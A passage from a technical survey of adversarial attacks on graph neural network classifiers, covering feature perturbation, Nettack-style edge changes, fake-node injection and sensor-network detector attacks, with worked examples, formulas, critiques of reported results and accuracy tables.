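On Citeseer, 16 of 200 three-hop attacks (8%) succeeded against a two-layer GCN. The altered features cannot have propagated from three hops away, because a two-layer GCN only uses nodes within two hops of the target node. In those 16 attacks, either the model already predicted the chosen class or the altered node was closer than three hops.

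Takahashi does not say that he excluded the model's existing prediction when drawing the random class. If he drew evenly from all six Citeseer classes, about 33 of the 200 attacks would have succeeded without changing the prediction, twice as many as observed. If he excluded the node's true label instead, the draw could match the prediction only at misclassified nodes. With 30% of nodes misclassified and five classes left to draw from, that gives 6%, or 12 attacks, which is close to the observed number. But such matches should then also have occurred at four hops against the same model, where the success rate was 0%, and at least occasionally on Cora-ML, where no attack from outside the receptive field succeeded.

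An error in the hop counts would fit the pattern better. If roughly one in twelve Citeseer pairs recorded as three hops apart were really two hops apart, and a similar share of those recorded as four hops apart were really three, the two-layer model would show about 8% at three hops and nothing at four. The three-layer model would show a few percent at four, as it did. This is a guess from the numbers, and the paper has no check that would confirm it. Under either explanation, the Citeseer success rates inside the receptive field may be a few points too high.

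The mean change of 44.7 for the lowest-scoring nodes on Cora-ML is also odd, because the largest possible Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{1433}\approx37.9$ if all 1,433 features stay between 0 and 1. Either some features left the stated range or the figure is not a Euclidean distance. The paper's table labels it "L2 loss", so it may be a squared distance, in which case the typical change was below 7.

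The printed algorithm records a success only when the second term of the objective is negative, which never happens. It also starts the search halfway between the original features and 1, because a rescaling step is missing. The code that produced the results presumably did neither. None of this undermines the main finding that a two-layer GCN can be attacked from two hops away, but the reported sizes of the changes are too unreliable to show how small such an attack can be.

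### Flipping whole words only

Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tested a similar attack under tighter limits in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*. It also alters one node after training, using gradients to choose the changes. On networks with 0/1 features, it can only add or remove whole words, and must change fewer words than an average paper contains. The table gives the accuracy after the attack, in percent, so any wrong class counts as a success for the attacker. The nodes in the Twitter network are user accounts.

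| Node altered | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Random, at least two hops away | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Random, anywhere within reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Neighbour with the fewest edges | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

On the three citation networks, altering the target itself did the most damage, followed by altering a neighbour with few edges, and then altering a distant node. This is the order that the thresholds in the four-node graph suggest. On Twitter, altering the neighbour did more damage than altering the target, although that result varied a lot between runs.

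The effect from two or more hops away is far weaker than in PoisonProbe's results. Accuracy on Cora fell by four points, whereas PoisonProbe could force a chosen class in 92% of cases at two hops. The experiments differ in other ways, such as the share of labelled nodes, but the most likely reasons are the ban on fractional words and the cap on the number of words. According to the paper's abstract, an attacker can force any target into a chosen label through an arbitrary node, but most predictions on Cora survived even when the attacker rewrote the target's own features.

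An attacker who can choose which node to change is much more dangerous than one who must change a random one. Picking the neighbour with the fewest edges requires knowing only the graph, yet on the three citation networks it worked slightly better than picking the node with the largest gradient.

### Choosing nodes without access to the model

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, studied attackers who can alter only a few nodes and want to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Their method replaces the gradients with random-walk scores that need only the edges. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) gave this approach a firmer basis in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*. They assume an attacker who sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions. The attacker picks a set $S$ of nodes, none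 of them with a very high degree, and adds the same vector $\epsilon$ to the features of each.

To predict the effect, they reuse the assumption behind Xu and colleagues' random-walk theorem, that every path through the ReLUs is active with equal probability. The expected scores of node $j$ then shift in proportion to $\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji}$, where $B_{ji}$ is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$. Node $j$ is misclassified once

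$$\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji}>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\frac{\text{margin of }j\text{ before the attack}}{\text{margin lost per unit of influence}}.$$

The denominator depends on $\epsilon$ and the trained weights. In the four-node graph with plain averaging, $t$ has an output of 1, and adding −4 to a node's feature lowers $t$'s output by 4 times that node's influence, so $\theta_t=0.25$. The walk from $t$ ends at $b$ with probability 0.278, at $a$ with 0.222 and at $m$ with 0.111. Changing $b$ alone therefore flips $t$, as does changing $a$ and $m$ together, but changing only one of $a$ and $m$ does not.

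Choosing which nodes to alter has the same form as influence maximisation, a problem from social network research. The problem is to choose a few people to adopt an idea first so that as many others as possible adopt it too. Each person adopts the idea once the combined influence of their contacts passes a personal threshold. In the attack, the altered nodes correspond to the first adopters, and the misclassified nodes to the people who adopt the idea later. However, the influence acts only once, because a misclassified node doesn't go on to alter others.

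Finding the best set is NP-hard even when all thresholds are known, and here the attacker doesn't know them. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the thresholds as random. If small positive thresholds are more common than large ones, the expected number of misclassified nodes is submodular: each added node increases it by less as the set grows. The attacker can then build the set greedily, adding the node that increases this number most at each step, and there is a guaranteed limit on how far the result falls short of the best set. For three Cora nodes they show, the thresholds mostly followed the assumed pattern over 1,000 trained GCNs.

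One version of the method, InfMax-Unif, assumes uniformly distributed thresholds and maximises

$$\sum_j\min\left(\sum_{i\in S}B_{ji},\,0.01\right).$$

The method counts the total influence on each node only up to 0.01, so it spreads the altered nodes over the graph. Without this cap, it would pick the nodes with the largest total influence, even if they all influenced the same targets.

Altering the features of a deliberately chosen 1% of nodes lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.5% to 68.8%. Altering randomly chosen nodes lowered it to 77.6%, so about half of the damage came from the choice of nodes. A seven-layer jumping knowledge network, which had been slightly more accurate than the GCN, fell to 56.5%. This larger drop would be expected if more layers let each altered node reach more targets, although the two models also differ in other ways.

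The size of the change is a serious weakness in this experiment. The attack shifts 2% of the features, about 29 words on Cora, by 10 in either direction, although the original values are only 0 and 1. A mean is very sensitive to outliers this large, and no text could produce the negative values. Ma and colleagues also tried shifts between 0 and 1, and found that the method without the cap was sometimes better on GCNs when the shifts were very small.

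### GAIM

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, also use influence, but they keep each feature within its valid range. They choose the node and its new features together, whereas Ma and colleagues add the same fixed vector to every node they change.

Their attacker trains a linear surrogate, the simplified GCN without ReLU. In it, changing feature $d$ of node $i$ by $\epsilon_d$ raises the score of class $c$ over the predicted class $\hat c$ at node $j$ by

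$$(\hat A^L)_{ij}\,(W_{dc}-W_{d\hat c})\,\epsilon_d .$$

Each feature contributes separately, so the best attack is easy to find. The attacker sets each feature to its upper or lower limit, whichever helps, and keeps only the few changes that contribute most. If their total contribution exceeds the margin of $j$, node $i$ can flip $j$. The influence score of $i$ is the largest number of nodes it can flip into the same wrong class. The score counts only one class because the attacker must later combine the changes found for different targets, and changes that push towards different classes could cancel out.

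In the example of the four papers about "neuron" and "theorem", the two-layer model classifies paper $t$ as "neuron" by a margin of 0.371. Paper $b$ contains "neuron" and has a weight of 0.340, so swapping its word for "theorem" shifts the balance by 0.680 and changes the prediction for $t$. Paper $m$ also influences $t$, but it already contains "theorem" and lacks "neuron", so no valid change to its words would help flip the prediction. A score based on the edges alone does not reflect this limit.

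Yang and colleagues compared GAIM with InfMax in their own experiments. In both sets of experiments below, the attacker alters 1% of the nodes and 2% of their features and cannot alter the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. The figures are the percentage accuracy of a two-layer GCN.

| Nodes chosen by | Cora: Ma and colleagues | Citeseer | Pubmed | Cora: Yang and colleagues | Citeseer | Pubmed |
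|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5 | 75.0 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 74.9 | 85.0 |
| Random | 77.6 | 69.7 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 70.9 | 81.3 |
| Highest permitted degree | 73.4 | 63.9 | 73.2 | 80.0 | 65.8 | 74.3 |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8 | 60.7 | 69.5 | 83.5 | 65.1 | 81.8 |
| GAIM | – | – | – | 67.6 | 57.1 | 61.1 |

GAIM did the most damage to the GCN on all three networks. InfMax-Unif did no better than random choice on Cora and Pubmed, though it had done much better in the original paper. The random attack was also weaker than in the original, which suggests smaller feature changes. Yang and colleagues say they copied the original settings but do not state how large the shift was. A smaller shift would raise every threshold $\theta_j$ in proportion, and a cap of 0.01 would then make InfMax count nodes as flipped long before they actually flip. Choosing the best-connected nodes allowed worked better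 in that case.

Most of GAIM's advantage over altering random nodes seems to come from how it changes the features, not from which nodes it chooses. In one test on Cora, accuracy was 82.6% when random nodes were altered and 67.4% under the full method. When Yang and colleagues gave all altered nodes the same change, accuracy fell only to 77.7%, so tailoring the features to each node accounts for about 10 of the 15 points. GAIM was not always the strongest attack. Against a GAT on Cora, it lowered accuracy to 61.2%, while InfMax-Unif lowered it to 52.7%.

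On Reddit, a network of 232,965 posts, altering 0.1% of the nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%, while altering random nodes barely lowered it. The features are continuous, and the attack could set each one anywhere between the smallest and largest values in the whole dataset, so a feature that normally varies little could take an extreme value. Yang and colleagues attribute the large drop to this wide range. On Flickr, a network of images, the GCN's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 44.5%, not far below the 46.1% reached with the best simple heuristic.

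### Sensor networks and newer feature attacks

Attacks on features alone make most sense where nobody can change the edges. The usual example is a sensor network, where the physical plant determines which readings depend on each other. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) attacks detectors that flag a sensor when its reading departs from what the other sensors predict. It assumes that the operator has secured the target sensor, so the attacker can hide or fake an anomaly there only by falsifying other sensors' readings.

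Their attack, BETA, trains a surrogate model by querying the detector. It then uses a graph neural network explainer to find the nodes that most affect the target, keeps the five best-connected, and adjusts their readings by gradient steps. Readings run from 0 to 1, and no change may exceed 0.1. The tests covered two detectors based on graph attention and three networks: a water treatment testbed, a water distribution testbed and the air-quality sensors of a Californian city. The F1 score fell by an average of 50 points for one detector and 36 for the other.

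These networks have only 41 to 127 sensors, so five sensors make up 4% to 12% of the graph, far more than the 1% in the citation experiments. One of the detectors was also fragile even to random changes. On the air-quality network, replacing the readings of five random sensors with random values lowered its F1 score from 0.98 to 0.37, and BETA brought it only slightly lower, to 0.28. However, the random values could lie anywhere in the normal range, while BETA was limited to changes of 0.1. Random values lowered the other detector's score only from 0.85 to 0.79, while BETA lowered it to 0.55.

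*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) objects to the feature attacks of Finkelshtein and colleagues because changing an existing node requires permission. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) attacks only edges for a similar reason. A fraudster can simulate transactions with a bank's customers more easily than change a customer's recorded age.

Several newer attacks avoid the problem by adding a new node and setting its features. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) starts from inconspicuous features and changes a fixed number of them, using earlier attempts to learn which ones matter. It does not need a surrogate model. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* adds a single node and limits how many of its features may be nonzero. Both must also choose where to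 attach the new node.

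## Adding edges, removing edges and attaching new nodes

A new edge makes two nodes neighbours, so each starts to receive the other's message. It also raises the degree of both nodes, so a GCN gives less weight to the messages they already received. Suppose every feature in the four-node graph is +1 and an attacker attaches a new node $w$, with a feature of −4, to $t$. The weights in the two-layer linear output for $t$ change as follows.

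| Node | Feature | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | 0.389 | 0.396 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0.222 | 0.168 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.340 | 0.265 |
| $m$ | 1 | 0.136 | 0.118 |
| $w$ | −4 | – | 0.265 |

The output for $t$ falls from 1.087 to −0.113, so the predicted class flips. The message from $w$ accounts for 1.061 of the fall, and changes in the other nodes' weights account for the remaining 0.140. The weight of $t$ itself rises slightly because a walk can now go from $t$ to $w$ and back.

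In a single layer, the new edge multiplies the weights that $t$ gives to $a$ and $b$ by $\sqrt{3/4}$, or 0.87, compared with 3/4 for a plain mean. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, derive these factors for any degree. They point out that Kipf and Welling's weighting also shrinks the messages that $t$ sends to its neighbours, which a plain mean does not, and argue that this makes a standard GCN easier to attack with a few edges. The gap in their test on single targets is too small to support this argument, as the standard GCN classified 8% correctly on Cora and 9% on Citeseer, compared with 9% and 11% for the plain mean.

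If an attacker can attach $w$ only to $a$, the attack is much weaker. The output for $t$ falls to 0.564, and the feature of $w$ would have to be below −9.5 to flip it.

Deleting an edge cannot flip the prediction for $t$ in this example. Without the edge to $b$ the output is 0.924, and without the edge to $a$ it is 1.000. Every remaining input and every weight is positive, so no deletion anywhere in the graph can make the sum negative. A deletion can flip the prediction when the neighbours' features have opposite signs. If $a$ had a feature of −3, the output for $t$ would be 0.199 on the clean graph and −0.437 after deleting the edge to $b$, because $b$ was keeping the output positive.

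### How Nettack chooses its changes

In a real graph, the attacker has to find a damaging change among thousands of candidates. An exact search would also have to train a new model for every candidate graph. Nettack avoids this by training a linear surrogate, $\hat A^2XW$, once on the clean graph and keeping $W$ fixed. For a target $t$ whose class is $c_0$, Zügner and colleagues define the surrogate loss

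$$\mathcal L=\max_{c\ne c_0}\left(\hat A^2XW\right)_{tc}-\left(\hat A^2XW\right)_{tc_0},$$

which becomes positive once another class overtakes $c_0$. At each step, Nettack computes the loss that would follow from each permitted edge change and each permitted feature change. It makes the change with the highest loss and repeats this until it has used up the budget.

The example of four papers about "neuron" and "theorem" is small enough to work through one step by hand. Suppose $W$ scores each topic by its own word, $t$ is the target and the attack is direct. The loss is then the total weight on "theorem" minus the total weight on "neuron".

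| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | −0.371 |
| Delete the edge to $b$ | 0.090 |
| Remove "neuron" from $t$ | 0.018 |
| Add "theorem" to $t$ | 0.018 |
| Add an edge to $m$ | −0.090 |
| Delete the edge to $a$ | −1.000 |

Nettack would delete the edge to $b$. Deletion is more effective than addition here because the only edge the attacker can add is to $m$, which already influences $t$ through $a$. On Cora-ML, by contrast, there are about 2,800 possible new neighbours.

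Multiplying the matrices again to compute the loss for each candidate change would be slow. The entry of $\hat A^2$ for $t$ and $u$ is the sum of $1/\tilde d_k$ over the two-step walks from $t$ to $u$, where $k$ is the middle node, divided by $\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_u}$. Changing one edge alters only a few of these terms, so Nettack subtracts the old ones and adds the new ones. For example, the weight of $m$ in the output for $t$ has a single term, 1/3 for the walk through $a$. Attaching $w$ to $t$ leaves that term as it is and changes only the factor in front, from $1/\sqrt{3\cdot2}$ to $1/\sqrt{4\cdot2}$, so the weight drops from 0.136 to 0.118. Nettack can then compute the new loss quickly, because $XW$ does not depend on the edges and only nodes within two hops of $t$ have nonzero weights. Feature changes are even easier to evaluate, because each contributes separately in a linear model.

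An attacker could instead take the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of $A$ and change the entry with the largest derivative. This is often misleading, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge and the attacker has to add or remove a whole edge. Zügner and colleagues compared the derivatives with the effects of changing whole edges on their surrogate, and found that some derivatives even had the wrong sign.

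Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, reduce this error by using integrated gradients, which average the derivative over a series of steps between an empty or full graph and the actual one. Their attack left 4% of 100 random targets correctly classified on Cora-ML and 6% on Citeseer with ordinary derivatives, compared with 0% and 1% with integrated gradients.

### Keeping the changes inconspicuous

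Nettack makes a change only if the graph still passes two tests. The first compares degree distributions. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly as a power of $d$. Nettack fits a power law to the original graph, to the altered graph and to both together, and uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether one curve describes both graphs about as well as two separate curves. Zügner and colleagues set the threshold so strictly that the test would reject 95% of pairs of graphs whose degrees came from the same power law.

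The test is strict about the graph as a whole but reveals little about changes to the target, because a paper that goes from three citations to eight barely affects the distribution over 2,810 papers.

The second test applies to words. Removing a word is always allowed. To add word $i$ to a paper whose words are $S$, Nettack computes

$$p(i\mid S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper, and $d_j$ is the number of words that occur together with $j$. This is the chance of reaching $i$ by picking one of the paper's words at random and moving to a random companion of that word. It must exceed half of the highest value possible for the paper. Common words that appear alongside almost everything have a large $d_j$ and therefore add little to the total.

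In papers on neural networks, the restricted attack mostly altered words such as "bayesian" and "inference", which occur in other papers on the topic. Without the restriction, the attack also used "david", which occurs in none of them. The restricted attack still succeeded. When it could change both edges and words, it needed about three changes on average to alter the surrogate's prediction for a target. Edge changes raised the loss more than word changes did.

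### How often Nettack succeeds

Zügner and colleagues tested the attack on 40 targets in each of five random splits. They chose the targets from the nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margin, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. The attack could make up to $d+2$ changes for a target with $d$ edges. The indirect attack could alter only five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. After each attack, they trained a new model on the altered graph. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly.

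| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Derivative-based, direct | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Random new edges at the target | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack, indirect | 67 | 62 | 86 |

Nettack chose its changes using a linear model with weights from the clean graph, but its direct attack still made a newly trained nonlinear model misclassify almost every target. The indirect attack, which makes carefully chosen changes at the target's neighbours, was much weaker. On all three networks it did less damage than the random baseline, which connects the target itself to arbitrary nodes of other classes.

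The indirect attack had the least effect on Polblogs. Nodes there have about 27 edges on average, so five neighbours are a small part of the target's neighbourhood. The blogs also have no word features, so the attack can only change edges.

High-degree targets fell almost as often as the rest.

| Degree of the target | Correct before (%) | Correct after direct attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 87.8 | 0.3 |
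| 6–10 | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| 11–20 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 21–100 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Over 100 | 100 | 5.0 |

The budget grows with degree, so a node with 100 edges faces 102 changes, and having many neighbours then offers little protection.

All these attacks assume that the attacker sees the whole graph. In another test on Cora, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the part of the graph nearest the target, trained the surrogate on that part, and copied the changes into the full graph. The direct attack still worked well with 10% of the graph, but the indirect attack needed 75% and more changes.

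### Changing the graph before training

Retraining on the altered graph gives the attacker a second way to cause harm, through the trained weights that all nodes share.

Suppose the two-layer linear model has a single trainable weight, and $b$, labelled "positive", is the only labelled node. On the clean graph, the aggregated input at $b$ is positive, so training makes the weight positive and the model classifies all four nodes as positive. If the attacker attaches $w$, whose feature is −4, to $b$ before training, the aggregated input at $b$ becomes −0.639, and the weight must be negative to reproduce $b$'s label. The model still classifies $b$, the node under attack, correctly, but it misclassifies $t$, $a$ and $m$, because their aggregated inputs are still positive. Node $m$ is misclassified even though $w$ is four hops away, outside $m$'s two-layer receptive field.

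With 140 labelled papers instead of one, a single corrupted node would rarely determine the weights. An attacker who wants to damage the whole graph this way has to choose many changes that work together, and can judge them only after training. This is a bi-level problem, in which the attacker chooses the graph at the outer level and trains the model on it at the inner level.

Nettack avoids the inner level by fixing its surrogate's weights. Metattack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, accounts for training by treating the edges like hyperparameters and computing how the loss after training would change with each of them. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, summarise this type of attack as optimising the adjacency matrix to degrade the model's performance as far as possible. The attacker has to compute derivatives through the training steps, which takes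 far more computation than updating a few entries of $\hat A^2$.

Changes to the training graph can also harm models that don't pass messages. Zügner and colleagues trained DeepWalk on graphs in which Nettack had changed only edges, then fitted a classifier to the resulting vectors. The share of correctly classified targets fell from 82% to 2% on Cora-ML, from 71% to 1% on Citeseer and from 63% to 6% on Polblogs.

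The attack transfers to DeepWalk because DeepWalk learns its vectors from random walks. If a target with three edges gains five new ones, on average five of every eight steps that leave it go to neighbours the attacker chose. The target then appears near papers on another topic in the walks, so DeepWalk gives it a vector similar to theirs. The weakness therefore extends to any method that infers a node's class from its connections.

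Column networks, another neural design that combines neighbours' vectors, were harder to fool. After the direct attack, they still classified 17% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on Polblogs. The indirect attack on Polblogs backfired against DeepWalk, raising its score from 63% to 91%.

### Edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues looked at what four attacks on GCNs, including Nettack, changed. The attacks added edges more often than they deleted them and tended to connect the target to nodes with different words and labels.

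Wu and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them. The index is 1 for two papers that both contain only "neuron", and 0 for a "neuron" paper and a "theorem" paper. For nodes that a GCN classified with high confidence on Cora-ML, a derivative-based attack greatly increased the number of neighbours with a low index. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper that had three edges. It deleted the edge to a paper with an index of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target, but changed no words, although it could have.

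Changing words alone generally failed to change the target's predicted class in these experiments. Adding an edge brings in the neighbour's entire feature vector, while changing a word alters only one entry, and both count equally towards the budget. The feature attacks in the previous section could succeed because they changed many words at once.

The pattern also makes the attacks easier to detect, and Wu and colleagues use it in a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes. But their evidence doesn't show whether the attacks favour neighbours with different words or neighbours with different labels. Papers with different labels in a citation network usually also have different words, so an attack that selects neighbours only for having a different label will also connect papers with different words.

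*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* combines dissimilarity with degree in one score. For a possible new edge between target $u$ and node $v$, the "link noise" is

$$\mathrm{LN}(u,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_u+1)(\tilde d_v+1)}}\left(-\sum_i p_{u,i}\log p_{v,i}\right),$$

where $p_{u,i}$ is the probability that a surrogate GCN gives to class $i$ at node $u$. The first factor is the weight that the new neighbour would have in one layer. The second is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which is large when $v$ almost certainly does not belong to the classes that $u$ probably belongs to. If $t$ is the target, a node without edges would have a weight of 0.354 and a node with nine edges a weight of 0.151. The better-connected node has to be 2.3 times as dissimilar to get the same score. The ranking in *GUARD* also divides by the square root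 of the degree.

The study uses this score in three attacks, which take place after training and only add edges at the target. NGA adds the edges with the most noise. NMA uses the score only to shortlist edges, then adds the one that most lowers the surrogate's confidence in the true class, and repeats. NMAB keeps several promising combinations of edges instead of only the best one. The number of added edges was limited to the target's degree, and the targets were 1,000 random test nodes per network. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

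| Attack | Cora: GCN | Cora: GAT | Citeseer: GCN | Citeseer: GAT | Pubmed: GCN | Pubmed: GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (edges only) | 90.4 | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 96.8 | 91.1 |
| NGA | 74.7 | 46.3 | 62.2 | 60.2 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| NMA | 93.6 | 60.8 | 93.4 | 63.7 | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| NMAB | 96.8 | 65.8 | 95.3 | 67.0 | 98.4 | 89.5 |

NGA calculates its score once and never checks the effect of the edges it adds, yet it flipped most GCN predictions. Weight and dissimilarity therefore account for much of what makes an edge harmful. The gap between NGA and NMA shows that these two factors don't account for everything. For example, they leave out how the first new edges change the effect of later ones.

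The new attacks have an advantage over Nettack against the GCN because they use a GCN to choose their changes, whereas Nettack uses the linear model. In attacks on the linear model, Nettack did better on Cora and Pubmed. The new attacks' clearer advantage is speed. On Pubmed, NMA took 1.4 seconds per target, compared with 30.9 for Nettack.

The neighbours that NMA chose had an average of 1.2 to 1.7 edges, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 for all nodes in these networks, partly because the shortlist already favours nodes with few edges. Almost none of the chosen nodes shared the target's class. On Cora, 31% belonged to the runner-up class, which the model rated second most likely for the target, and 69% belonged to other classes. The study presents this as evidence against attacks that use only the runner-up class. But the runner-up's share was still nearly twice the 17% or so expected if NMA had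 chosen evenly among Cora's six wrong classes.

For one target on Cora, the study also compared combinations of shortlisted edges. The best single edge lowered the probability of the true class by 0.32, the best pair by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47. The best pair contained the best single edge, and the best three contained the best pair. A greedy search loses little when the best combinations are nested like this, although one target is a small sample.

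### Edge changes that reinforce each other

Changes that share an end can strengthen or cancel each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate this for typical features instead of the worst possible ones. Let $x$ hold one random feature value per node, and let $K$ be the matrix of average products, so that $K_{uv}$ is the average of $x_ux_v$. If an attack changes the matrix that a layer multiplies by, and $E$ is the difference between the old and new matrices, the average squared change in the output is

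$$\mathbb E\lVert Ex\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(EKE^\top).$$

For a layer that simply adds up the neighbours' values, without self-connections or degree weights, this becomes

$$\sum_{\{u,v\}}(K_{uu}+K_{vv})+2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}}\sigma_{uv}\sigma_{uv'}K_{vv'}.$$

The first sum covers the changed edges, and the second covers pairs of changed edges that meet at a node $u$. The sign $\sigma$ is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one.

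Suppose every value is +1 in one community and −1 in another. Adding two edges that share no node changes the sums at four nodes by 1 each, so the squared changes total 4. If both edges connect the same node $u$ to nodes in the other community, the sum at $u$ changes by 2 and the sums at its two new neighbours change by 1 each, so the total is $4+1+1=6$. Deleting an edge between $u$ and a node in its own community and adding one from $u$ to the other community also gives 6. Adding one edge from $u$ to the other community and deleting another gives only 2, because the two changes cancel at $u$.

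The most effective pattern therefore concentrates changes on the same nodes, removing their edges to similar nodes and adding edges to dissimilar ones. DICE, an older heuristic, removes edges within communities and adds edges between them, and Zhang and colleagues offer the formula as an explanation of why it works.

The formula also shows that a large change in the output need not be harmful, which limits this approach. In the first sum, an edge counts the same whether or not the nodes it connects are similar. A new neighbour from the target's own class moves the output as far as one from another class, but towards the correct answer.

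Prob-PGD, the attack that Zhang and colleagues build from the formula, has this weakness. It looks for the set of edge changes with the largest $\operatorname{tr}(EKE^\top)$. There are too many sets to try them all, so it lets each edge change take fractional values, improves those values by gradient steps that stay within the budget, and then converts them back to whole edges. It uses no labels and does not target particular nodes.

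Zhang and colleagues changed 1,000 edges in Cora after training, equal to about 18% of the network's edges. Accuracy changed as follows.

| Model | No attack | 1,000 random changes | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.06% | 78.30% | 77.88% |
| Linear GCN | 80.33% | 78.12% | 77.49% |
| GIN (simplified) | 74.92% | 71.75% | 56.67% |

The GCN lost barely two points, and random changes did almost as much damage. GIN lost 18 points, probably because it sums over neighbours without dividing by degree, so adding many edges to one node can make its sum very large.

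GCNs are much more vulnerable to particular edge changes than to edge changes in general. Nettack nearly always flips a target node's prediction by changing a handful of edges selected for that node, while changing a thousand edges without regard to classes leaves most of Cora's predictions intact.

### Attaching fake nodes

An attacker who creates new nodes controls their features as well as their edges. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, adding $k$ fake nodes changes the matrices to

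$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A&B^\top\\B&C\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\X_{\text{fake}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker leaves $A$ and $X$ unchanged and chooses the edges between fake and real nodes ($B$), the edges among fake nodes ($C$), and the fake nodes' features. The simplest version of the attack starts with no edges or words for the fake nodes and repeatedly adds the edge and the word with the largest derivatives.

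A second version, Greedy-GAN, is also designed to make the fake nodes look real. It trains a small network to tell fake feature vectors from real ones and penalises the attack when that network succeeds. With this penalty, a separate classifier was worse at detecting the fake nodes. On Cora with Kipf and Welling's weighting, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.47.

To attack a single target, Wang and colleagues added three fake nodes with five edges each on average. Without retraining, the GCN classified only 8% of the targets correctly on Cora and 9% on Citeseer. They also attacked 100 random nodes at once, adding fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the network with about ten edges each. Accuracy on the 100 targets fell from 81% to 3% on Cora and from 73% to 4% on Citeseer, and the Greedy-GAN version reduced accuracy by about as much. Fake nodes with random features and edges lowered accuracy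 only to 79% and 69%.

The fake nodes are a small share of the network, but they add many edges relative to the number the targets already have. On Cora, 2.5% is about 68 fake nodes with some 680 edges. That is nearly seven edges for every target, while an average paper has only four real edges.

These edges were not divided in proportion to degree, and targets with more edges were more often still classified correctly. On Citeseer with a plain mean, for example, accuracy under attack was 4% for targets with up to five edges, 25% for those with six to ten, 50% for those with 11 to 20, and 100% for those with more than 20. Nettack's budget of $d+2$ hides this advantage because it grows with the target's degree $d$.

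Retraining on the altered graph did not help the defender, with accuracy on the 100 targets at 4% on Cora and 8% on Citeseer. But the fake nodes in these experiments also had labels, some random and some chosen by the attacker, which gave the attacker extra influence over the retrained model. An attacker would not have that extra influence over a system that learns from labels its own staff have checked.

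Forcing a particular wrong class was harder than causing an error of any kind. With three fake nodes, the attack worked for 73% to 90% of single targets, depending on the class. For groups of 100, the success rate was higher for large classes than for small ones.

Sampling neighbours offered no reliable protection either. Wang and colleagues attacked single nodes in GraphSAGE on the Reddit dataset, where the features are continuous. Changing existing edges lowered accuracy only from 98% to 95%, but fake nodes lowered it to 7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that continuous features make it easy for a fake node to introduce unusual values.

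### New nodes that only relay messages

A fake node can do harm even if all its features are zero, because over two layers it can pass the features of one real node to another. If a new node with a feature of 0 connected $t$ to an otherwise isolated node $z$, the feature of $z$ would reach the output for $t$ with a weight of 0.118.

The attack that Kohli and Sikdar call PEA relies on this effect. It takes place after training, and the attacker sees the model's output for each node but not its weights or training data. The new nodes have zero features and no edges to each other, and their edges to real nodes may have any weight. In a two-layer linear model without self-connections, let $S_v$ hold these edge weights. If the rest of the matrix stays fixed, the attack changes the scores of the real nodes by exactly

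$$S_vS_v^\top XW,$$

which corresponds to all the walks from a real node to a new node and on to a real node. The budget limits the sum of the squared weights in $S_v$.

Kohli and Sikdar prove that the change is largest when every new node's edge weights are proportional to the dominant eigenvector of $HH^\top$, where $H=XW$. That eigenvector gives the most weight to nodes whose scores best fit the strongest common pattern. An attacker who doesn't know $W$ can't compute $H$, so PEA substitutes the model's observed output. It then sets negative edge weights to zero because a simple input check could remove them.

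The attack needs one query and no surrogate model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the linear model lost. The last column gives the loss from the most damaging of four existing injection attacks.

| Network (clean accuracy) | New nodes | PEA | Random weights | Best existing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (86.9%) | 1% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
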